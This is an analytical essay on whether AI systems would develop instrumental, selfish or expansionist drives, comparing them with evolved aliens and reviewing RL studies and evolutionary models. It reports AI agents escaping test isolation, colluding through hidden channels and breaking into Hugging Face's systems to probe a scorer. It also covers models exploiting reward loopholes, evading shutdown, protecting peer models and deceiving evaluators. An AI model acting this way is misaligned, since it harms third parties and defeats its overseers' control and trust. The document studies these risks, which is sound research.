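Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its results, which is how the agent in the earlier example learned to ask for administrator access. Because it rewards success directly, it is the stage of training in which we might most expect instrumental behaviour to grow. A 2025 paper, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, examined whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, uses 76 written scenarios to test whether a model will try to evade shutdown, hack into computers, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, deceive people or pretend to share their aims. But the effect of reinforcement learning is hard to isolate by comparing finished models, because they usually differ in size and data too.

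Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by testing the same model at 16 stages of its training. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies saved during training. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and they counted a response as instrumental if it scored at least 0.5.

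The model gave instrumental responses to 25.0% of the scenarios after learning from example answers, and to 38.2% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check. The rate reached 46.1% early in that stage, then fell to 11.8% by the end.

The early rise is weak evidence that reinforcement learning increases instrumental responses, because 10 of the 16 scenarios in the net increase came before that stage began. The peak was also a single measurement, with rates of 34% just before it and 38% just after. The later fall has better support, since 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental responses between the first version and the last, and only 3 started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The rate for a larger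 model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts only 69% of the time on average, and 55% at the peak. The evaluation also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). Models of this type write out their reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning often makes that reasoning longer, so the later versions may have been cut off more often before reaching a plan the judge would count. InstrumentalEval also measures what a model writes about an imagined situation, which may differ from what it does with real tools.

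Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the fall may reflect what the training rewarded. Acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown doesn't help a model solve a maths problem. Training on flawed tasks can have quite different results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, such as a way to tamper with the reward. Models trained on the games by reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the loopholes without anyone telling them to.

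### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents attack software, when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most earlier evidence came from artificial scenarios, but this attack was real. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

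The agents might have sought unauthorized access to complete their tasks, or because they had a drive to gain it. METR's account mostly supports the first explanation. A fault in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents had found another way to get the required answers, but thought the automatic scorer would reject them. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

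METR understands that OpenAI hadn't built the scoring check the agents feared, so the answers they already had would have passed. An agent with a drive to break into systems wouldn't need a belief about scoring to act on it, but here the belief seems to have been central to the plan. Activity around the attack also declined when it turned up little of use for fooling the scorer, although many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, which would have reduced activity anyway.

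Concern for their own scores doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. A number of these agents believed their own runs were already beyond saving, so they had little to lose or gain. According to METR, agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began quickly took part. At least one agent, quoted in the *Brief independent investigation*, called the activity malicious and refused.

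The inclination to help other agents is therefore a better candidate for a built-in drive than the break-in, but it could equally be imitation. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. One suggested explanation is that the models had learned from human data how people protect those they care about. Training on tasks could also have encouraged cooperation. OpenAI has said agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. If this improved their scores, training would have reinforced it.

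METR couldn't settle this because its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and its investigators couldn't run the main model involved to test how it behaved in other situations. They also relied on other AI systems to read most of the long records. The 700 agents aren't independent cases either, because they came from only a few models and read one another's messages.

### Telling the three causes apart

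To separate the causes, we can change one feature of the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. The table shows what we would expect if only one cause were at work.

| Change | Instrumental reasoning | Built-in drive | Imitation of human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make survival or extra resources useless to the agent | The behaviour stops | It continues | It continues if a person in the scene would do the same |
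| Describe the same situation in plain technical terms | No change | Little change | It weakens |
| Make resources useful in a way that human writing never mentions | It appears once the agent works out the benefit | No change | It doesn't appear |
| Test copies from before and after reinforcement learning | It grows if the agent gets better at planning | It grows if the training rewarded it | It is there from the start |

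*Why Did My Model Do That?* found changes of this kind by far the most effective way to check a suspected motive, but warned that it can be hard to know what a change has altered, as the revised arithmetic tests illustrate. It recommends combining several unrelated methods. A behavior may also have none of these three causes. In one case, DeepSeek R1 deceived people to stay consistent with what it appeared to have done earlier.

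The causes can also work together. A model might learn from human text that resources are useful, apply that idea to its own task, and earn higher scores for it until the behavior becomes a habit. An experiment could still measure how much each cause contributes.

Suppose an agent has a task to do and could take over extra servers that nobody has offered it. The servers would help with the task in half the runs and be useless in the other half. Separately, half the runs describe the situation as a desperate struggle for survival, and half as a dry list of equipment. Suppose the agent takes useful servers in 70% of runs with the survival story and 60% with the list, and useless servers in 30% and 20%, respectively. Usefulness would then add 40 percentage points and the story 10. The agent would still take useless servers in 20% of runs with the list, which might come from a built-in drive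 or from mistakes. If a copy from before reinforcement learning did so in only 2% of those runs, reinforcement learning probably produced most of that 20%.

A decisive experiment would need to vary at least three more things:

- Whether the agent gets its goal from instructions or from training. One reader of the shutdown debate suggested this, because a clear instruction can easily override another instruction but might not override a goal that training has built in.
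- Whether the agent thinks it is in a test. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply without an advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of cases. With a warning, it did so in 89%.
- Whether the agent has learned from human text. An agent that learned a simulated world from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, couldn't be imitating people if it took more territory than it needed.

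Researchers could also put agents shaped by simulated natural selection into the same world as trained agents, with the same resources and opportunities to spread. That would test fairly directly how well the behavior of evolved agents predicts that of trained ones, at least for simple agents.

### How far the sample reaches

Most of the models in these experiments got their goals from a few paragraphs of instructions and pursued them for a short time. Even a rational agent has little reason to gather resources if its task ends in ten minutes, so the lack of a survival drive in such tests is weak evidence that an agent with a lasting goal would lack one too.

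The results don't show a clear trend with capability that we could extend to more advanced agents. In Palisade's tests, the three most capable models resisted shutdown the most. In the simulated world, some of the larger models were the most willing to cross the poison. The larger OLMo model gave more instrumental responses than the smaller one, both before and after reinforcement learning. These experiments measured different behaviours, and each covered only a few models.

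The models are also similar because they learned from overlapping collections of human text and companies train them to follow instructions and avoid obvious harm. A hundred such models would therefore provide less independent evidence than a hundred civilizations with separate histories. If they all accept shutdown, that may reflect how a few developers train their models, and another developer could train a system very differently.

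No AI system has yet had the chance to expand as a civilization could. Masumori and Ikegami's world was 30 squares across and held at most 60 agents in the test where some settled and others explored. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained unauthorized access to real systems, but many of their runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, so we don't know whether they would have stopped taking over systems once they had what they needed.

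## Could AI systems come under natural selection themselves?

A network doesn't have to survive or reproduce while engineers train it. But companies train many systems, copy the ones that do well and build later ones from them. If that amounts to natural selection, AI systems could acquire the drives of living things and gradually become more like evolved aliens, despite their different origin.

### Lewontin's conditions and Hendrycks's argument

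In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies or behaviour.
2. These differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Fitness is heritable, so the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. According to *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich's reply, he reasoned that there are many AI systems, that some are fitter than others, and that developers keep and copy some features more than others.

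Hendrycks then argued that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as kinship or repeated dealings, and he doubted that these would exist between people and far more capable machines. He expected competition between companies and between countries to make people hand over more and more decisions to AI. Whoever adopted the most effective agents would win, and he thought those agents would tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

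### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. They use a 2009 framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which places populations on several scales from marginal to "paradigmatic" cases of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal because they multiply without mutating. The table compares AI development with a typical animal population.

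| Feature | Paradigmatic population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Very accurate, with rare random errors | Nearly perfect for files, so most new variants may have to come from designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rival companies' products |
| Selection | Blind | By people who can predict some of the results |

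A complex trait usually evolves through many small improvements within one line of descent. A company may interrupt that accumulation if it replaces its AI design or borrows a competitor's, which is a reason to doubt that selfishness would build up gradually. But borrowing can also help a trait spread. Antibiotic resistance spreads quickly partly because bacteria pass the genes for it to unrelated bacteria.

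Boudry and Friederich's main consideration is who does the selecting. Dogs, one of Drexler's examples, meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, but breeders have often killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Hendrycks treated natural and artificial selection alike because the distinction has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology, but point out that his evidence for selfishness comes from blind selection, so we can't assume that selection by people will have the same result.

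They define domestication as human control over reproduction, so AI systems are still domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domestication doesn't make the systems safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

### Can selection by people produce deception?

As with the unwanted goals discussed earlier, a selfish system might hide its selfishness from developers, but this doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness and deception grew over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them. They know of no convincing reason to expect this.

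Barnyard grass, a weed in rice fields, is a partial counterexample. It has evolved to look like young rice because farmers pulled up the plants they could recognize. The farmers knew which plants they wanted, and the resemblance evolved without any intent to deceive. People who select by appearance can therefore gradually produce concealment.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where people control all reproduction. Each program designs its successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people give them. Harris assumes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one earned by real capability and the other by deceiving the evaluators, and that the two evolve independently. Under some further conditions, selection drives both to the highest levels the programs can reach.

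Suppose an honest program gets 10 units of computing power for its successors, while an equally capable program gets 14 because it also fools its evaluators. If the same ratio holds in each generation, the deceptive line will be about 29 times as large as the honest one after ten generations. Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tests instead of human judgement. Fooling people would then no longer help programs, though they might still exploit flaws in the tests.

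The model's evaluators never get better at spotting deception, though Boudry and Friederich expect developers to do so. The model does show that human control of reproduction isn't enough to prevent deception from evolving, because the people in control also have to be able to tell what they are selecting.

### Competition and safety

Competition might prevent developers from selecting for safety even if they knew how, but Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite competition between companies and between countries. Airlines that neglect safety can lose passengers. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

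They acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses and is harder to understand. They reply that a wide range of uses also means AI is tested in many ways, and that breeders selected crops and animals successfully for centuries without understanding genetics. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but these accidents didn't produce a general tendency towards selfishness.

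The comparison with airlines depends on who bears the risk. Passengers can die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. If an AI agent makes money for its owner by taking resources from other people, the owner may be satisfied with it. Market selection would then favour the behaviour unless regulators or courts made the owner pay for the harm.

### What AIs would pass on to their successors

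Lewontin's third condition is less certain for AI systems that design their own successors. Mutations in living things are mostly small, and later mutations can approximately reverse them, but an AI system might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which evolution never returns to an earlier program.

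Without mutation, the average fitness of a biological population rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If half the population leaves one descendant each and the other half leaves three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5. Harris shows that fitness needn't rise in his model and can even fall towards zero, because a successful program might design poor successors.

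A program's long-run success depends on what he calls its lineage exponent, roughly the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies in each generation. Suppose one program has three successors and each of its descendants has only one, while another program and all its descendants have two each. After ten generations, the first program has 3 descendants and the second has 1,024.

Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself, so later redesigns can't eliminate a successful program.

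Inheritance matters for the comparison with aliens because competition can't build up a drive that successors don't inherit. If AI systems redesigned one another from scratch, each generation's motives might have little to do with those of the last. But an AI system with its own goal might deliberately give its successors the same goal so that they would help achieve it, and this instrumental reasoning could provide the inheritance that natural selection needs.

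The model is very simple. Its programs don't communicate, combine their code or change how they design successors in response to what people do. Harris presents the model as a first attempt, and its conclusions about alignment are provisional.

### When selection favours helping people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers AI systems that may need human help to survive. Its basic unit, an instance, is a fixed amount of computing power. A lineage consists of instances with the same heritable policy, such as copies from one model family. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance can spend all its resources on making more instances ("self-directed" behaviour) or give up a share c to provide a service to people ("aligned" behaviour).

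In each cycle there is also a probability p of a failure that affects the whole lineage, because its instances share software and hardware. Suppose people restore only aligned instances after a failure and the lineage can't restore itself. If a fraction f of its instances are aligned, its long-run growth rate is

p log(fh) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − fc)),

where h is the number of instances that each restored instance contributes to the next cycle, and m is the number that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal cycle. When p is less than c, growth is fastest at f = p/c.

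For example, if p is 5% and c is 10%, the best fraction is one half. Suppose m = 2 and h = 1, and three lineages of equal size go through 100 cycles, with failures in five of them.

| Lineage | Growth in a normal cycle | Growth in a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None aligned | × 2 | × 0 | Dies out at the first failure |
| Half aligned | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | Ends largest |
| All aligned | × 1.8 | × 1 | Ends about a fifth as large as the half-aligned lineage |

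Relative to the fully aligned lineage, the half-aligned one grows by a factor of about 170 over the 95 normal cycles and shrinks by a factor of 32 over the five failures. None of the instances needs to care about people. Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal cycles but reduces its losses in failures, and selection favours lineages that help the right amount.

The insurance loses value if the lineage can restore itself. Let a be its own restoring capacity divided by the capacity that people provide. The best fraction then becomes

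f = p/c − (1 − p)a,

which in this example reaches zero when a is about 0.53. If failures occur in only 2% of cycles, it reaches zero at about 0.2. A lineage can therefore stop gaining from alignment well before it can restore itself as well as people can.

People also have to recognize which instances have helped them. In the example with 5% failures and no self-restoration, suppose people restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. Selection favours some alignment only if s is above about 74%.

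Rewards in normal cycles can support full alignment. If B is the reward as a share of an instance's normal output, selection favours full alignment when

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c.

Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of the rewards replacing relatedness. If helping takes 10% of output and the reward is worth 20%, people have to reward correctly at least 75% of the time.

### How the incentive can disappear

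Lo and Zhao find several ways selection can undermine alignment. A growing AI population may have to share a limited amount of human help. Lineages may put resources into restoring themselves, and they switch to this entirely once it gives more protection for the same resources. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the alignment it encourages, whether or not they check. If those who check get no extra benefit, selection among people eliminates checking.

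Penalizing self-directed systems can help, but only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. In one example, evaluators misclassify 10% of systems, real compliance reduces a system's output by 10%, and faking compliance reduces it by 15%. Real compliance does best when the penalty takes between about 12% and 56% of a system's output. Self-direction does best under smaller penalties, and faking does best under larger ones because evaluators wrongly penalize some compliant systems but no convincing fakes.

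Alignment may also not last after human control ends. If a fully aligned lineage uses 5% of its output in each cycle to help people and gains no advantage from doing so, its size relative to a self-directed lineage falls to about 8% of what it was after 50 cycles. Lo and Zhao estimate that a human generation contains between 25 and 120 such cycles.

Chance can also decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations, every run had the same starting conditions and differed only in the timing of failures. The human population secured lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of runs. If real civilizations were similarly sensitive to chance, even one that closely resembled ours would be a weak guide to our future.

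Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody knows realistic values for most of the model's quantities, and it reduces behaviour to two choices. Still, the model helps explain how the comparison with evolved creatures could become more accurate. Wild organisms have no outside party that restores them as a reward for being helpful. When the model removes that party, helping uses up resources and brings nothing in return, so selection favours using every resource for reproduction.

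### Does working for others protect us?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) draws much the same contrast as Hossaini. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves, and natural selection has given them guides to what helps or harms them, such as a dislike of bitter tastes. Language models produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

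This seems a reasonable description of how language models differ from organisms, but Lo and Zhao's model doesn't require a lineage to start with any such drive. If some policies lead to more copies, they become more common. The first self-copying molecules on Earth had no drives either, but selection eventually produced animals that do among their descendants.

Selection could plausibly keep AI systems useful while people control which ones to copy. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, expects systems that serve us slightly better to multiply and those that don't do what we want to die out. But in Harris's model, selecting systems that please evaluators can also favour systems that deceive them. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection stops favouring usefulness if people can't identify it or if AI systems no longer need people's help. Working for others is therefore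 a safeguard only under certain conditions, and selection could remove them.

Heylighen also objects to instrumental convergence directly, arguing that it can't happen because no physical computer could work out a complete utility function for the real world, which has too many possible outcomes to evaluate. But an agent can learn that energy or money is useful for many tasks without a complete calculation. Animals can't evaluate every outcome either, and by Heylighen's own account they manage with rough guides such as taste.

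### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could come under natural selection if they copied themselves without human supervision. Such systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Given a source of variation and many generations of competition for computing power and money, they could evolve animal-like drives to dominate and to resist being switched off.

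The two philosophers also think that intelligent aliens may well share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power, unless they have completely left their evolutionary origins behind. The same goes for aliens designed by evolved aliens. AI systems also have evolved designers, but the systems needn't share these vices as long as their designers select against them.

Even feral systems might direct their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich think that sufficiently intelligent AI systems would plan their own development, and they doubt that superintelligent ones would leave it to natural selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this kind of evolution. When learning works well enough, lineages that generate and test new versions of themselves adapt faster than those that rely on natural selection alone. But if they test against the wrong target,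 searching more only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

In the model, each generation faces one of two environments, and only individuals whose behaviour suits it reproduce. If the two environments are equally common, the best lineage splits its members equally between the two behaviours. A lineage with a 90–10 split will typically grow only 60% as much per generation, and after ten generations it will be about 0.6% as large as the best one.

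Natural selection can still act on agents that plan, because some plans lead to more copies than others. A planner with any other aim could leave fewer copies than one that aimed only at copying itself. But selection requires at least two competing lineages, so a single AI system that controlled all copying could keep whatever goals it had.

### When evolved agents would be a fair comparison

Evolved agents become a fair comparison for AI to the extent that four conditions hold:

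- AI systems copy themselves without needing anyone's permission.
- The copies inherit their motives, with enough variation for selection to act on.
- Resources are scarce, so some lineages grow at the expense of others.
- No outside selector, such as a developer or regulator, decides which systems continue.

The comparison is weaker if any one of these conditions is missing. Copies that never vary can't evolve, and a drive that helps a system gain resources brings little advantage if every system already has plenty. If someone outside chooses which systems survive, the result depends on what they want and can detect.

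Some current AI systems meet some of the conditions for natural selection. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents modify their own code, test the new versions and keep successful changes for later generations. It has variation and inheritance, but people chose the tests and can stop the process, so it is closer to a breeding programme than to a wild population.

If all four conditions did hold, evolution could be fast. A variant with a 10% advantage needs a hundred generations to take over. That would take 25 to 100 years with the training cycles that Lo and Zhao assume, but about four days for programs that copied themselves every hour. Selection could then produce a built-in drive for computing power, even if the original systems had sought it only to finish their tasks.

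Feral AI systems would still differ from most animals in how they treated one another. Identical copies have a relatedness of 1, so by Hamilton's rule selection favours any sacrifice that helps another copy more than it harms the copy making it. A lineage of copies might cooperate like the cells of a body while competing fiercely with other lineages. Aliens that reproduced by cloning would be a better comparison for such a lineage than aliens with families like ours.

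The new drives would also reflect the place where they evolved. Programs that had competed for computers on Earth would be no more likely than a planet's animals to have a built-in drive to travel to other stars.

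## Would a visible alien civilization be run by evolved beings or by machines?

The objection that aliens evolved, unlike AI systems, depends on evolved beings still running any civilization we could see. Several astronomers and philosophers think machines would have taken over long before. If so, searches for visible expansion have been looking for artificial agents, and step 5, from aliens to AI, is a smaller inference than it first appears.

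### The argument from timescales

A postbiological civilization is one whose dominant agents are machines descended from the work of evolved beings. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argues that most intelligence in the universe may now be of this kind. He has three premises:

1. The oldest civilizations could be billions of years old. Dick allows about five billion years for intelligence to evolve, as on Earth, and estimates that it could have appeared in our galaxy four or five billion years ago.
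2. A technological civilization can last much longer than a century, which is about how long humans have had radio.
3. In the long run, culture changes minds more than natural selection does, and it eventually produces artificial ones.

Dick admits that we know almost nothing about how long civilizations last. His argument doesn't require them to last very long, though, because culture can transform a civilization within a few thousand years.

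In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio say they think chemistry limits the size and speed of living brains, and that machines may overtake humans within a century or two. The machines could then last for billions of years. Life around a star older than the Sun could have had a head start of a billion years or more, so we would be very unlikely to observe its civilization during the brief period when living creatures ran it.

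Suppose living beings run a technological civilization for 1,000 years and machines run it for the next billion. At a random moment in its history, the chance of finding living beings in charge is about one in a million. Even if only one civilization in a hundred makes this change and the rest die out after 1,000 years, machines still run about 99.99% of the civilizations that exist at any time. But if the other ninety-nine also last a billion years, still run by living beings, machines run only about 1%.

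The argument therefore works only if living civilizations either die out early or nearly always hand over to machines. We have no completed example of a handover. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider suggests that it may take only a few hundred years, but she is judging from humanity, which hasn't finished the process. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that AI with human-level abilities may arrive before the end of this decade and that far more capable systems could follow rapidly. That would make the human case short, but it wouldn't tell us whether other species would build such machines or let them take charge.

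De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to quantify the argument. He ran the Drake equation many times with randomly chosen values for both biological and artificial civilizations. He assumed that building an interstellar AI was an extra step, as hard as learning to communicate between the stars. The table gives his results for the Milky Way.

| Assumption | Artificial intelligence dominates | Living intelligence dominates | Neither exists |
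|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lifetime of 1,000 years for living civilizations and 1 million for artificial ones | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| 1 million years for both | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| 1,000 years for living civilizations and 100 million for artificial ones | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Lifetimes as in the first row, but life very rarely begins | 3.5% | 1.5% | 95% |

Artificial intelligence leads in every row, partly because De Visscher treats the galaxy as dominated by artificial intelligence whenever it contains at least one artificial civilization, however many living ones it also contains. In the second row, artificial intelligence comes out ahead even though the median number of living civilizations is 68 and the median number of artificial ones is 0.7. De Visscher justifies the rule by arguing that machines would spread much faster than living beings. That is plausible, but it assumes that machines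 would expand, which is still in question.

Interstellar travel gives a better reason to expect machines among the civilizations we could see. A machine can travel for thousands of years without food, air or company, and its makers can send many copies in case most fail. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. That is roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours.

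However, machines might do the travelling while evolved beings make the decisions. Frank Tipler, whose argument about self-copying probes helped to establish the Fermi paradox, imagined that an intelligent living species would still control the probes. A galaxy full of machines would then reflect the wishes of evolved beings. Only a postbiological civilization, in which machines make the decisions, would be direct evidence about artificial agents.

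### What machines might keep from their makers

Even if machines made the decisions, they might have inherited some of their motives from evolved beings. Schneider suggests that some of the first superintelligent machines, meaning machines much more intelligent than their makers in every respect, could have minds roughly modelled on living brains and might keep goals such as reproduction and survival. In *Alien Minds*, she calls these machines biologically inspired superintelligences. According to a discussion of her work on the website Conscious Entities, she expects this type to predominate because copying a brain's design is probably the quickest route to a conscious machine. She also thinks we can draw some tentative conclusions about such minds, even if we could never fully understand them.

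Schneider doesn't claim the resemblance would last. Machines that kept improving themselves might soon become unrecognizable, although some might choose to keep features of the species that inspired them. Even if a machine replaced every feature it had borrowed from a brain, it might still want what its first version wanted, for the same reason that an AI system might pass its goal on to its successors.

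It then matters whether the first version wanted what its makers wanted. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an online essay about the values of space-faring civilizations, suggested that the range of values might narrow and then widen. Natural selection favours values that help creatures leave descendants, and culture and the risk of self-destruction narrow the range further. Then some species build superintelligent AI and fail to give it their values. The commenter expected these machines' values to be closer to a random draw from all possible values than any living species' values are.

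Postbiological civilizations would therefore be a mixture of machines that have the goals their makers intended and machines that don't. The first group's goals would go back to natural selection, so these machines would be little better than living aliens as a guide to agents that evolution didn't shape. The second group would be closer to the agents in the random-goals claim. Our own AI could turn out either way, and the second group would be the more useful comparison if our developers also fail to give it the goals they intend.

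### Would machines stay at home?

Rees and Livio use the postbiological argument to explain why we have seen no sign of aliens. They argue that machines would develop without natural selection and "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". Such machines could spend a billion years leading quiet, contemplative lives. We imagine aliens as aggressive and expansionist, they say, because natural selection favored those of our ancestors who survived in competition with others.

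Rees and Livio's argument resembles Zador and LeCun's argument that AI needn't want to dominate, and both leave out instrumental reasons to expand. Rees and Livio claim only that machines *need not* expand. But if there are many civilizations, an explanation of the silence has to cover nearly all of them, because a single exception could become visible. Rees and Livio end by saying that we won't be able to fathom the machines' motives, which is a good reason not to assume those motives are contemplative.

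Sergey Popov gave a different reason for restraint in 2026. As Ivliev describes it, civilizations may leave more and more of their decisions to AI, and rational AI may see no point in expanding if the main reasons are prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that there are other reasons, such as scientific observation and keeping copies of a civilization's knowledge and living things in case of disaster. He thinks rational machines would expand, but slowly and without much waste heat. He estimates that probes from a small number of launches could multiply and spread to between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

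De Visscher's machines are similar. He starts with a probe tasked with keeping its makers' species alive, then argues that it would also try to preserve itself and become more intelligent, because both would help with the task. This is instrumental convergence under another name. The machines would spread fast and far, but they would work diffusely and treat any detectable signal as a waste of resources. Ivliev and De Visscher both show how machines could have convergent goals without making a galaxy unusually bright in the infrared, as Lane showed for aliens in general.

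De Visscher and Ivliev disagree about what our failure to find anything means. De Visscher thinks the machines may be all around us but uninterested. Ivliev thinks we should have found some trace of them in or near the solar system, so probably no civilization within reach of us became able to build them. Ivliev's conclusion depends on how thoroughly we have searched for small objects, and a dormant 10-kilogram probe would be much easier to miss than a galaxy without starlight.

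*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) restates the Fermi paradox as the question of why we don't see machines colonizing the galaxy. It suggests that machines don't become conscious, since otherwise we would see them doing so. But bacteria have colonized nearly every habitat on Earth, and few people think they needed consciousness to do it. The paper also argues that alien civilizations die out as their populations shrink. If they die out before they can build self-sufficient machines, the fact that we don't see any isn't evidence about what such machines would be like.

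An Earth scientist answered Rees and Livio in an online essay with two main points. The first is that expansion brings natural selection back. A message takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so distant copies of a machine couldn't stay synchronized. They would also have to adapt to local materials and energy sources. Variation would build up, and selection could act on it. The scientist concludes that a machine determined to avoid natural selection would have to stay at home.

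The more accurately the machines copied themselves, the more slowly variation would build up. Suppose they make a billion copies, the top of Ivliev's range, and each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of acquiring a heritable change in its motives. The chance of at least one such change is about 63%. If the machines check each copy well enough to reduce the risk per copy to one in a trillion, the overall chance falls to about 0.1%. Copying errors are therefore avoidable in principle. Deliberate changes are harder to avoid, because a machine that has to solve new problems thousands of light-years from home may need the freedom to redesign itself.

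The essay's argument explains why machines that have started to spread might become keener on spreading, but not why they would start. The contemplative machines that Rees and Livio describe never start spreading.

The essay's second point is meant to fill that gap. If AI is the reason we see no living aliens, it must have been aggressive enough to destroy its makers and then completely uninterested in expanding, which seems contrived. This is a fair objection to the claim that we see no aliens because AI killed them. It is less of a problem for Rees and Livio, who say only that machines may overtake or transcend their makers. The combination is also possible, since a machine with a limited goal might destroy its makers because only they could switch it off, and then have no reason to expand to other stars.

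Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, argues that the typical alien's character may not determine what we observe. Even if most advanced species are "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", some of them may carelessly build a superintelligence. Citing Omohundro and Bostrom on instrumental convergence, Olson suggests that these accidents could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

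Suppose a thousand species reach this stage, 999 of them stay around one star each, and one has an accident that spreads through 100,000 galaxies. If those galaxies have 100 million stars each, the other 999 species occupy about one in ten billion of the stars in use. An astronomer who saw only the engineered galaxies would get the wrong idea of what most species are like.

Olson takes the convergence thesis as a premise, so his argument doesn't independently support it. He assumes that a typical superintelligence maximizes a utility function and cares about nothing else, but many of Drexler's proposed designs would not fit that description. A species of monks might also have less reason than others to build a powerful AI. However, the argument requires only a few accidents, and an otherwise peaceful species could still make one mistake.

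### How expansion selects what we see

Olson's accidents are one case of a more general effect. Whatever most civilizations want, the ones that expand occupy most of the occupied space. This happens even if civilizations never compete, because those that don't expand take up less room.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, built a model of the civilizations that do expand, which they call "grabby". In the model, grabby civilizations appear at random places, spread in every direction at the same constant speed and visibly change the regions they control. They stop only when they meet one another, and no new civilization of this kind begins inside their territory. The model has three adjustable numbers:

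- The power, n, describes how the chance of a civilization appearing grows with time. If life has to pass n very unlikely steps on the way, the chance that it has passed them all by time T is proportional to Tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues take n = 6 as their middle estimate, so twice the time makes success 64 times as likely.
- The timescale sets how common these civilizations are. To estimate it, Hanson and colleagues treat the present date on Earth as typical of the dates at which such civilizations begin.
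- The speed is how fast they spread. Hanson and colleagues infer that it must be high from the fact that we don't see any of their territory in the sky.

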